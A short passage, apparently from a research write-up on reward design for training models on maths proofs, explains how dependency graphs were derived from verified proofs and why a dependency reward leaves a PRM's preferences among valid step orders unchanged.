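They also had an unusually reliable source of dependencies. For each training program, they started from a verified proof and tested which sets of invariants hold together, so the graph didn't depend on how a model phrased its reasoning. Most written maths solutions can't be tested this way. Adding a dependency reward to a PRM's reward would also not cancel the PRM's preferences among valid orders, because the dependency reward is the same for all of them.
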